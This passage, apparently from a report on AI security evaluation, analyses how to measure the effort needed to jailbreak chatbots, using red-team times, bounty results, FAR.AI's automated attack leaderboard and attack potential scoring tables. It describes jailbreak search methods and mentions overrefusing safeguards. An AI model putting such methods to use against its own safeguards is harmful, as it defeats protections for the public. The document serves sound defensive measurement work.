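These differences are nearly as large as the 40-fold rise, which makes the rise harder to interpret. The Institute doesn't name the two systems. If they came from different developers, much of the gap could reflect differences between companies rather than six months of progress. The UK government announced the result as a rise "between model generations", which suggests a general trend that two systems can't establish. Newer models also don't become much harder to jailbreak just by being more capable. In data from a public competition, the Institute found that capability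 explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. It thinks the developer's investment in defences matters most.

The two times also measure different kinds of work. On the first system, the experts spent ten minutes finding and applying a vulnerability that was already public, so that figure excludes the effort its discoverer spent. On the second, they had to develop a new attack. In the terms of the smartcard table, the first time is close to exploitation and the second is identification. Ten minutes was still the right figure for anyone attacking the first system that day, because the method was available, but it doesn't show how long the experts would have needed if nobody had published the method.

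Davies, who leads the red team, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones. One difficulty is that, according to Davies, the team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. If the experts were more skilled when they attacked the second system, the 40-fold figure understates how much stronger its safeguards were.

### What a report of expert time should state

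A reader needs six facts to interpret a time:

- Who attacked, and how skilled they were. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did. In a draft framework for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic separates skill with language models from skill in the harmful field, such as hacking. Many people have one without the other, so a report should describe both.
- What the attackers knew beforehand. This includes public jailbreaks, attacks on earlier models and experience with the same developer's safeguards.
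- What access they had. In one collaboration, OpenAI gave the Institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, model versions with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some of its mitigations and enforcement during testing. Like open samples of a smartcard, this access shortens the search, and an outsider would probably need longer.
- What counted as success. The Institute required answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. It warns that its success rates measure whether the model complied, which may not show whether a novice could use the answers.
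- When the attackers stopped. Some teams stop at the first success, while others work for a fixed period. A team that gives up after two days has learned only that the attack takes longer than two days, and leaving such failures out makes the average time too low.
- Whose time the figure covers. Four people working together for six hours spend 24 person-hours. Computer time needs a separate figure, especially since the AI Security Institute introduced an automated attack on the best-defended systems in February 2026.

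### Figures from 2026

Few of the figures published since then come with all six facts. In April 2026, OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.5 system card that the Institute had developed a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests in six hours of expert red-teaming. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version. A configuration problem prevented the Institute from verifying the final version.

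The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) repeated the figure in May as "about six hours". Neither source gives the number of people who worked on the attack. The Times reporter watched four experts attack another chatbot together, using an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts. If a team of four also attacked GPT-5.5, six hours of elapsed time would mean 24 hours of work, while six hours of total work might have taken the team only an hour and a half. The similarity between these six hours and the earlier seven doesn't show that safeguards had stopped improving, because one attack was on cyber safeguards and the other on biological ones, and the Institute had already found that the type of request can make a 30-fold difference.

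According to OpenAI, the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of testing up to GPT-5.6's launch, often within hours. The testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy it enforced, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Real attackers don't have this information. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that the Institute reported, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Four private organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, but this is calendar time, and the actual work could have taken a few days or thousands of hours.

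OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that four private organisations found no jailbreak that met its criteria, which were to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies block and to preserve the model's ability to carry out the task. These criteria are sensible, because a jailbreak that leaves the model confused is of little use to an attacker. But the card doesn't state how many people took part in the tests or how long they worked, so the reader can't tell whether the defences were strong or the tests were short. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added defences against them.

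Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows why testers have to define a successful jailbreak to fit the product. When its classifiers detect a cyberattack request, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. An attacker may therefore get an answer from the weaker model, so testers should count a success only if the answer shows Fable 5's level of skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that breaking these safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Readers can't compare that conclusion with the six hours for GPT-5.5 unless they know how much time and what access the attackers had.

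### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

Anthropic has also had large groups of outsiders attack its Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check what users send to the model and what it answers. In a bounty programme that Anthropic described in early 2025, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. They were offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one. However, the prototype also refused too many harmless requests, which probably made it harder to beat.

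In February 2025, Anthropic ran an eight-question public challenge for about a week. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got answers to all eight questions, but only one used a universal jailbreak to do so.

The successor system, Constitutional Classifiers++, was released in January 2026. It evaluates each answer in the context of the whole conversation, and a first check that uses little compute selects which exchanges need a more thorough one. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody got the protected model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would.

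### What one success in 3,700 hours can support

The public challenge's estimate of 3,700 hours per universal jailbreak is extremely uncertain because it is based on only one success. This is true even under the most convenient assumption, that every hour of work has the same small chance of success.

Write *θ* for the average number of hours per success and *T* for the hours worked. Under this assumption, the number of successes follows a Poisson distribution with mean *μ* = *T*/*θ*. The 95% range for *θ* runs between two extremes:

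- At the lower end, jailbreaks are so easy to find that seeing at most one would be surprising, with a probability of only 2.5%. This means (1 + *μ*)e^(−*μ*) = 0.025, so *μ* ≈ 5.57 and *θ* ≈ 3,700 / 5.57 ≈ 660 hours.
- At the upper end, jailbreaks are so hard to find that seeing even one would be equally surprising. This means 1 − e^(−*μ*) = 0.025, so *μ* ≈ 0.0253 and *θ* ≈ 3,700 / 0.0253 ≈ 146,000 hours.

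The upper end of the range is about 220 times the lower end. At 2,000 working hours a year, the range is four months to 73 years of one person's work.

The stopping rule also affects the result. If Anthropic had ended the challenge at the first success, the lower end would be about 1,000 hours instead of 660, because participants could not have gone on to find a second jailbreak.

When there are no successes, the data support only a lower limit on the average time to a success. If the average were 1,000 hours, the chance of no success in 3,000 hours would be e^(−3), or about 5%. So the bounty programme's results support, at 95% confidence, an average of more than 1,000 hours.

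| Test and definition of success | Hours | Successes | Hours per success at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty: one jailbreak for all ten questions | 3,000 | 0 | More than 1,000 |
| Challenge: one jailbreak for all eight questions | 3,700 | 1 | 660 to 146,000 |
| Challenge: all eight questions by any means | 3,700 | 4 | 360 to 3,400 |
| Successor system: all eight questions in detail | 1,700 | 0 | More than 570 |

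The successor has a lower limit than the prototype only because people attacked it for less time. It may well be the stronger system, but we can't tell from these hours. The two rows for the challenge cover the same participants and week, yet the best estimate falls from 3,700 hours to 925 if a separate trick for each question counts as success.

The same method gives very wide ranges when there is only one timing. If successes came at a constant rate, the Institute's single time of seven hours would be consistent with an average of anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours, and the ratio between the averages for its two systems could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 1,600. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because a skilled team working through a plan depends less on luck than this model assumes. The change from a public method to a new and complex one is also evidence that the second system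 was harder to jailbreak. But repeated trials would be needed to tell whether it was 10 or 100 times harder.

### Why the rate is not constant

Attackers learn as they work, so they usually make more progress in their tenth hour than in their first. If finding a jailbreak takes 20 hours of learning the safeguards, 3,700 people who try for an hour each will never find it, but one person who keeps going will find it within three working days. Neither the crowd's total hours nor the simple average reflects this difference.

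Participants also share what they find. If one posts a trick and nine others copy it, the calculation above would treat the ten successes as independent, even though they came from one discovery. Sharing can continue from one test to the next. According to OpenAI, many of its outside red-teamers build up knowledge and techniques over several launches, so their hours on a new model build on earlier work. The defences can also change during a test. OpenAI improved GPT-5.6's safeguards while the private organisations were testing them, so later hours were spent attacking a stronger system.

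Differences in skill probably distort the figure most. In Anthropic's challenge, the average participant spent about 11 hours. Suppose only five of the 339 participants were able to succeed, and that they would need an average of 50 hours each. Together the five would have worked for about 55 hours, so the expected number of successes would be about one, which is what happened. The true figure for a capable attacker would then be 50 hours, far below the range of 660 to 146,000 hours, which accounts for luck but not for most participants having no chance of succeeding.

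### A crowd's hours and one attacker's time

The 3,700 hours include time spent by people who followed other ideas and failed, which isn't part of the attack that worked. At 40 hours a week, 3,700 hours would take one person nearly two years, but the participant who found the universal jailbreak did so within the week or so that the challenge was open. Entering 3,700 hours as the elapsed time in an attack potential table would therefore greatly overstate how long the attack took.

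The winner's time, by contrast, may greatly understate how long an equally skilled person would need, because the fastest of 339 people may have been lucky as well as skilled.

The crowd's total is still useful for predicting how soon *somebody* will find a jailbreak. If *k* people attack at once and the rate is constant, the first success comes, on average, after each person has spent *θ*/*k* hours. With *θ* at 3,700 hours and 1,000 people trying for an hour a day, that is less than four days. A developer with a billion users should probably worry more about this figure than about how long one attacker would take, since anyone can use a jailbreak once one person posts it online.

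To measure one attacker's time, testers could recruit several people of similar, stated skill and have them work separately with the same access and time limit. Suppose ten experts get up to 40 hours each. Six succeed, after 5, 9, 14, 22, 30 and 37 hours, and four run out of time. Together, the ten experts spend 277 hours, or about 46 hours per success. Half of the experts succeed within 30 hours, which is the figure that best matches GlobalPlatform's 50% rule. Ignoring the four who failed would lower the average from about 46 hours per success to 19.5.

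This would take at most 400 hours of expert work, about a ninth of the time Anthropic's participants spent. Testers could use the same design to find out whether safeguards have improved or only the attackers have changed. They would randomly assign new recruits to the old or new model and give them all the same list of public jailbreaks.

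## Measuring what it costs to find a jailbreak automatically

Paying ten experts to attack a model for up to 40 hours each is expensive, and testers would have to repeat the exercise for every new model. A cheaper method is to have a program run many ready-made attacks, then divide the money spent by the number that work to get an average cost per jailbreak.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, used this method in July 2026 to compare four leading models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *AI Security Leaderboard*.

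### 1,500 attacks and 360 requests

The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and wrote software that can combine them in more than 100 million ways. The software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500, favouring building blocks that tend to work.

The team combined these attacks with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain (75%).

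Trying every attack with every request on four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts. To save money, the team tested in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. Each attack gets 8 requests and advances if at least 4 succeed.
2. The remaining attacks get 24 new requests and advance if at least 12 succeed.
3. The attacks that are left get all 72 requests and need at least 54 successes.

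The first stage discards few good attacks. One that works on exactly 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing it.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 (6.3%) | 18 (1.8%) | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | 385 (77%) | 231 (46%) | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | No success | No success |

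The counts understate the value of expertise because the expert's pool was half the size. The expert's choices were about 12 times as likely to work as random ones on Grok 4.5 and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Gemini, choosing at random would take about 56 attempts per success, compared with about two for the expert.

Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the expert's success rates had a correlation of 0.93 with those of random search. Random search therefore seems good enough for ranking weak models, even though it makes them look harder to break than they are. The prices leave out the expert's pay, which may well be more than $58 an hour, so an attacker who wants a single jailbreak for Grok 4.5 might save money by searching at random.

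Each of the 63 jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) worked in at least one domain, but none was universal for biology. FAR.AI therefore overstated the result when it wrote that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on the model in every domain.

These results describe models from July, and the order of the developers may have changed since. In August, the security company F5 (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had entered its model security index at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which agrees with FAR.AI. But in F5's later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, the newer Grok 4.7 High is third, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. F5 uses a different test, so this doesn't show what a jailbreak for Grok 4.7 would cost, but a buyer shouldn't assume that the $58 still applies.

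### A formula for one attacker's cost

The $58 is an average over 63 successes, whereas a real attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what an attacker would spend before finding the first. Their attacker takes the attacks in random order and tries each on 8 requests. If at least half of these succeed, the attacker continues to 103 requests to confirm that the attack is universal. The estimate is

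*cost* = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*N* / *W*) × *D*,

where

- *c* is the average price of one request
- *s* is the average chance that an attack passes the first 8 requests
- *N* is the number of attacks in the pool
- *W* is the number of attacks expected to pass both tests
- *D* is a correction for near-duplicates.

The full test needs 103 requests because chance affects small samples more. An attack with a true success rate of 70% would still succeed on at least 54 of 72 requests (75%) about one time in five. With 103 requests, the test wrongly accepts an attack with a true rate at the 75% limit at most 5% of the time, and correctly accepts one with a true rate of 85% at least 80% of the time.

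For the correction, the researchers compare the building blocks in each pair of attacks. The overlap is the number of blocks in both attacks divided by the number in either, ignoring blocks that every attack contains. If *n* attacks work equally well and each pair has overlap *r*, the correction simplifies to

*D* = 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*.

Ten completely different attacks give *D* = 1. Ten identical ones give *D* = 10, so the formula treats them as a single success.

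Suppose a pool contains 1,000 attacks, each request costs $0.10, and the average attack has a 10% chance of passing the first test, which takes 8 requests. The second test takes another 95 requests. Twenty attacks are certain to pass both tests, and each pair of them has an overlap of 0.1. The attacker uses 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per attack on average and tries 1,000 / 20 = 50 attacks, which costs $87.50. Correcting for overlap multiplies this by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the final estimate is about $254.

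The correction seems wrong for this attacker. Someone who tries the attacks in the pool in random order reaches the first of the 20 working ones after about 50 tries, whether or not the 20 resemble each other, so $87.50 is the better estimate in this example. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block many near-duplicates with one fix.

The simple average and the formula can also identify different domains as a model's weakest. FAR.AI's announcement gives a cost of $24 for cyberattack requests on Grok 4.5 and describes this as the model's weakest domain. The formula gives $206 for the same domain, compared with $102 for chemical weapons. The $206 figure is the highest among the four domains where random search found a universal jailbreak.

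### The $14,200 limit

If no attack works, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. In this case, Timm and colleagues replace *W* with about 3, by the same reasoning that turned the 3,000 hours of Anthropic's bounty programme into a limit of 1,000 hours. With 1,000 random attacks in the pool, an attacker would then have to try at least 334 on average, which the researchers estimate would cost more than $14,200.

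This limit applies to the average attacker, and some would succeed sooner. If one attack in 334 worked, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of finding one within the first 35 tries, for about $1,500. As with hours of red-teaming, ten times as many failed attacks would have raised the limit tenfold, even if the model stayed the same.

The $14,200 figure is puzzling because it is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and for Grok and Gemini in biology, even though the formula includes each model's own prices. It is also the same for an attacker who skips the first test and gives every attack all 103 requests. By the formula, that attacker should pay far more than one who drops bad attacks after 8 requests. The figure therefore looks like a common ceiling rather than a separate calculation for each model. If $14,200 is right for the attacker who skips the first test,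 an attacker who uses the test and sees every attack fail it would reach the same limit for 8/103 of the money, or about $1,100.

FAR.AI's "hundredfold" difference between models therefore depends on which figures one compares:

| Measure | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Published limit for the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average, all domains | $58 | $278 | More than $14,200 |
| Formula with the first test, median domain | $164 | $393 | More than $14,200 |
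| Formula without the first test, median domain | $925 | $3,300 | More than $14,200 |

The lower limit is about 245 times Grok's cost in the first row, but only 15 times Grok's cost and 4 times Gemini's in the last. If $1,100 were used as the limit in the second row, it would be about 7 times Grok's cost. The true ratios could be larger in every case, because these are lower limits.

Timm and colleagues also varied the other assumptions. The full test needs between 21 and 441 requests, depending on how precisely the attacker wants to know the success rate, and the cost rises roughly in proportion. A stricter definition of "universal" makes a jailbreak cheaper to find. With the researchers' other settings, the full test needs 142 requests at a 60% threshold but only 25 at 90%, and this saving outweighs the effect of fewer attacks qualifying. A stricter goal should not make an attacker's work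 easier, so this result probably comes from the way the formula sets the sample size.

The order of the models stayed the same in all these checks. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the dollar amounts.

### Attackers without the tools, and attackers who adapt

The formula covers only the price of requests and assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's building blocks, its software, a set of test requests and an automatic grader. FAR.AI notes that anyone can find some of the building blocks in about fifteen minutes with a search engine, but turning them into a working test system takes far longer. Timm and colleagues accept that their prices are only a relative measure for people without the tools.

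The test also leaves out adaptive attacks, because running a separate search for each attack and request would have cost too much. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI confirms that the team chose not to use the hardest possible test.

Leaving them out matters most for the strongest models. FAR.AI also tried its 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak, but the AI Security Institute's experts had found one for cyberattack requests in six hours. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI changed the safeguards in between and the Institute had better access than an ordinary attacker. Still, finding no jailbreak with a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a skilled person would find none.

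Adaptive attacks can also change how models rank in robustness. The networking company Cisco attacked 15 models, first with single messages and then over several turns. Over several turns, the success rate was more than 54 percentage points higher for Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1 Fast, but lower for all three of Amazon's Nova models. The rate rose from 2.2% to 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.7% to 25% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports static and multi-turn tests separately in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, so readers can look for such differences.

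### Jailbreaks that the grader missed

Three automatic graders, all based on a small OpenAI model, judged whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful content. An attempt counted as a success only if all three agreed. To check the graders, five FAR.AI red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand, then reviewed the disagreements without knowing which verdict came from whom. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

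These misses can push a good attack's score below the 75% threshold. In biology, the graders missed 33% of jailbreaks. If they missed them at the same rate for every attack, an attack that worked on every request would score only 67% and not count as universal. This might help explain why random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models. It can't be the whole explanation, because the expert's attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3. The graders probably miss fewer of the detailed answers that the best attacks produce.

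Nobody knows how many jailbreaks the graders miss in answers from the strongest models, because none of the 200 answers checked from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 counted as a jailbreak after the review.

A model can also do well in such a test by refusing too much. Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked all 360 requests before the model began to answer, and FAR.AI did not test how often they block harmless ones. In December, Artificial Analysis's *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that counts both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. This is fairer to developers who avoid unnecessary refusals, but the combined score does not measure attacker effort.

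### Whether jailbroken answers are worse

FAR.AI's graders check whether an answer is specific and relevant, but not whether it is correct. If jailbreaks make models less competent, some of the 63 successes on Grok 4.5 would be of little use to an attacker, and a useful jailbreak would cost more than $58.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss of quality in *The Jailbreak Tax*. It is difficult to measure with real weapons questions, since few people can judge the answers and nobody should test them. The researchers instead made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology, and then jailbroke them. They defined

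*tax* = (*original accuracy* − *jailbroken accuracy*) / *original accuracy*,

counting only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. If a model normally gets 90% right and a jailbroken one gets 45%, the tax is 50%.

Researchers tested eight types of attack on three sizes of Llama 3.1 and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some attacks barely reduced the models' accuracy, while others reduced it by up to 92% in mathematics, even when both kinds bypassed the safeguards nearly every time.

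Stronger models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five Claude models. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Opus 4.6 with the most thinking time lost 7.7%. They advise developers not to rely on this loss of accuracy for safety.

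In this work, the tax shrank as models became more capable but did not disappear. Timm and colleagues cite it as showing that the tax does disappear, and use it to defend leaving accuracy out of their test. Across all the models, the tax was 12% on a test that relies mostly on recall and nearly 22% on one that requires more reasoning. In a small trial where a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a longer task by itself as an agent, the average loss was 40%. The loss may therefore be almost nothing for someone looking up a fact but large for someone who wants the model to complete a complicated project.

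Safeguards that force attackers to use more complicated jailbreaks may not raise the jailbreak tax. Jailbreaks that added more text tended to damage the answers more, but Zhu and colleagues found an exception when they tried the automated attack that the AI Security Institute introduced in February 2026. It got 92–100% of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers on three models, and reduced accuracy on the test questions by less than 5%. FAR.AI's test did not include this attack because it adapts to its target.

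The two methods would work well together. After finding a universal jailbreak, testers could apply it to harmless questions of similar difficulty and count the jailbreak only if the model keeps, for example, 80% of its accuracy. They would need to include long tasks, where accuracy may fall most.

### Success after a fixed number of attempts

Testers who don't want to estimate prices can report how often attacks succeed within a fixed number of attempts. FAR.AI did this for requests without a jailbreak, repeating each ten times. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none.

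The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. The last two columns below are calculated on the assumption that each attempt at a biological request has the same chance of success, independent of the other attempts.

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical, 1 attempt | Biological, 1 attempt | Biological, 10 attempts | Biological, 100 attempts |
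|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 25% | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 29% | 97% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 47% | More than 99% |

Gemini 4 Neon looks about twice as easy to break as GPT-6.2 Astra after one attempt, but the difference almost disappears after 100. The success rate for single attempts may therefore exaggerate how much better one model would withstand an attacker who keeps trying.

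The calculated columns are upper limits, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. If request *i* succeeds with chance *pᵢ* per attempt, the share that succeeds within *k* attempts is the average of

1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ

over all requests. For a given single-attempt rate, this average is highest when every *pᵢ* is the same. At the other extreme, 2.9% of requests might always succeed and the rest never. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra would then still be 2.9% after 100 attempts. Testers can tell these cases apart only by running the additional attempts, so they should publish results for 1, 10 and 100.

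Measuring the cost of finding a jailbreak also requires defining an attempt. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, each message from a participant counted as one. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and made 157,308 successful attacks, or one for every 36 messages. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

If every message had the average 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 160 messages would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The participants sent nearly 1,300 each on average, yet only 26% of them broke a model. Some probably gave up after a few messages, but differences in skill must also have been large. As with expert hours, a success rate per attempt is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports who made the attempts.

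## Turning jailbreak evidence into an attack potential score

An attack potential score covers the skill, time and resources that a success rate leaves out, but the Common Criteria and ENISA tables were written for products that people install or carry. A chatbot is a service that people use over the internet, so each factor must be adapted.

### What each factor means for a chatbot

Identification means the same thing for a chatbot service, but the meaning of exploitation changes slightly because there is no second copy to attack. Exploitation here means that another person uses the written-out jailbreak from their own account, for their own requests.

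| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes of searching | Days | Months |
| Expertise | Novice who copies a prompt (layman) | Practised user who adapts known jailbreaks (proficient) | Specialist who invents new ones (expert) |
| Knowledge | Published documentation (public) | Monitoring rules shared with outside testers (restricted), or filter designs kept within one team (sensitive) | The weights of a closed model, meaning the numbers it learned in training (critical) |
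| Access | One account that stays open | Dozens of accounts | Hundreds of accounts |
| Equipment | Chatbot subscription or simple script (standard) | Purpose-built attack software or a specially trained attacking model (specialised) | A helper model that its developer has not released (bespoke) |

Of the factors in an attack potential rating, time carries over best to jailbreaks. It includes all the time the attacker spent searching, even on ideas that failed. If a program searches unattended, evaluators could borrow ENISA's rule for hardware in protective casings and divide the running time by three.

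Expertise also applies to jailbreaks, once evaluators decide whether it means skill with language models or skill in the subject of the harmful request. In its draft framework, Anthropic lowers a jailbreak's capability score if only some of the answers work and the attacker needs domain expertise to identify those that do. In an attack potential table, the same problem would raise the expertise needed for exploitation.

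*SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on the cameras of self-driving cars, sets a precedent for rating knowledge. It applies the car industry's version of the table to a machine-learning system and bases the knowledge rating on whether the assumed attacker can see all, some or none of the system's internals. This is convenient, but it confuses what an attacker knows with how hard it was to find out. Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an attacker who studies all of them should still score 0 for knowledge.

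Access is the factor that carries over least well to AI systems. An account that the developer closes is a bit like a smartcard that the attacker destroys. If an attack takes 300 tries and the developer closes each account after 20, the attacker uses up 15 accounts. That is worth up to 4 points in the general table and 1 in the identification column of the smartcard table. But a new account may take only minutes to open, unless the developer checks identity documents. ENISA's formula for the largest practical number of samples doesn't help, because it depends on how many units the developer expects to make.

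The equipment used in a jailbreak is mostly software. Common Criteria classifies simple attack scripts as standard equipment, more extensive programs as specialised and very sophisticated software as bespoke. Evaluators can place a helper model on the same scale by how easily an attacker can get it.

### Privileged access and practice models

Privileged access, such as being able to read a safety monitor's reasoning, corresponds to an open sample of a smartcard, so evaluators would normally calculate the total with and without it and use the lower one.

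Suppose an expert with such access finds a jailbreak within a day, using standard equipment, and the developer guards the access closely enough to rate it "sensitive". The identification score is 12, made up of 1 for time, 5 for expertise, 1 for equipment and 5 for access. If an outsider would need nearly a month, the score without the access is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, and the lower score counts. Even if the outsider needed more than four months, the two scores would only tie at 12. So unless the access also reduces the expertise or equipment needed, the score for such a quick find depends on an estimate of how long an outsider would take. Testers could measure that time instead by giving a second group of experts ordinary accounts.

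A weaker or open-weight model on which the attacker can practise corresponds to a sibling product. CyberScoop's podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that also worked on leading systems. Sometimes no practice is needed. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers got past the newer model's safeguards 98–100% of the time in every domain. Evaluators of a new model should therefore start with public jailbreaks for its predecessors, because if one works, there is no search effort to score.

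### Scales that others have proposed

Several groups have proposed scores for attacks on AI systems, and some use the same factors as attack potential ratings. *RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring risks to machine-learning models, includes the attacker's time, knowledge and minimum computing resources. It builds on work by Breier and colleagues, who classified attacks by time, knowledge, goal and how specific the attack is.

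Scales made for jailbreaks put more weight on what the jailbreak achieves. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, uses this formula:

*score* = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*S* + 0.3*Q*),

where *V* is the share of vendors affected, *M* the share of models, *S* the share of harmful subjects the jailbreak can be adapted to, and *Q* the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% quality, scores 6.95. It would score 6.95 whether someone found it in a minute or a year, so the formula can't show how well a model resists attack.

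Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale comes closer. It has five levels, from 0 ("informational") to 4 ("critical"), and adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

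The last two are close to exploitation and identification, except that an easier attack gets more points instead of fewer. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (Resilient Cyber, 2026) reports that Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, proposed a rating that also covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

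Anthropic's scale suits its purpose of deciding how urgently a known jailbreak needs a response, but it works less well as a measure of resistance. A technique that takes months of specialist work and an easy one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential both score 0 for discoverability, whereas a Common Criteria evaluator would score them very differently. The total also mixes effort with harm, so it can change even if a jailbreak remains just as hard to find. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell. This is serious in December 2021, when the example assumes that no other tool can find the flaw, but scores 0 today, when every scanner detects it.

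Resilient Cyber adds that the same jailbreak matters far more on a model that controls a company's servers than on one that answers customers' questions. It also says people are unlikely to trust a scale run by the companies whose models it grades, and suggests that a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit for software security, run it instead. The newsletter's author helped to found OWASP's own AI scoring system, which is still in development. The concern about trust is reasonable, since Common Criteria keeps developers, laboratories and certification bodies separate for the same reason.

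### Three jailbreaks under both tables

The following scores are illustrations, not results from a laboratory. Two of the jailbreaks come from published tests and the third is hypothetical:

- **The $58 find.** An attacker with a toolkit like FAR.AI's searches at random for a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5. Assume an hour to set up the search and three hours of unattended running, which count as two hours of work in total.
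- **The seven-hour find.** An expert develops a new universal jailbreak for biological requests, as the AI Security Institute's experts did. Assume public information, ordinary equipment and one account.
- **The three-month find.** Three experts in different fields work full time for three months, write their own attack software and use up 40 accounts. They have no inside information.

The general table gives these scores:

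| Factor | $58 find | Seven-hour find | Three-month find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Expertise | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Equipment | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 32 |
| The model resists | No rating | No rating | High |

In the smartcard table, each cell shows identification plus exploitation:

| Factor | $58 find | Seven-hour find | Three-month find |
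|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 | 5 + 0 |
| Expertise | 2 + 0 | 5 + 0 | 7 + 0 |
| Knowledge | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Samples (accounts) | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 2 + 0 |
| Equipment | 3 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 3 + 2 |
| Total | 6 + 2 = 8 | 7 + 2 = 9 | 17 + 2 = 19 |
| The model resists | No rating | No rating | Basic |

Equipment is the hardest value to settle for the $58 find. A program that combines dozens of techniques seems specialised, but the attacker could write it from scratch. If a practised user needed nearly a month to write it, evaluators could count that month as time and rate the equipment as standard, and the totals would still be 7 and 8. If somebody released an easy-to-use version for free, the totals would fall to 0 and 4.

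Knowledge is the doubtful value for the seven-hour find. If the expert relied on restricted information, the totals would be 9 and 11, which are still too low for any level.

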